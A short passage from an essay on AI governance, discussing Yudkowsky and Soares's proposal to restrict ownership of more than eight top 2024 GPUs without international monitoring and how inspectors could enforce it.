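That building may shrink as developers learn to train models with less hardware. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. A single server large enough to run Mistral's Large 3 holds that many. Enforcing such a limit would mostly require inspectors and customs officers rather than air strikes, because so few GPUs could be hidden in a garage.
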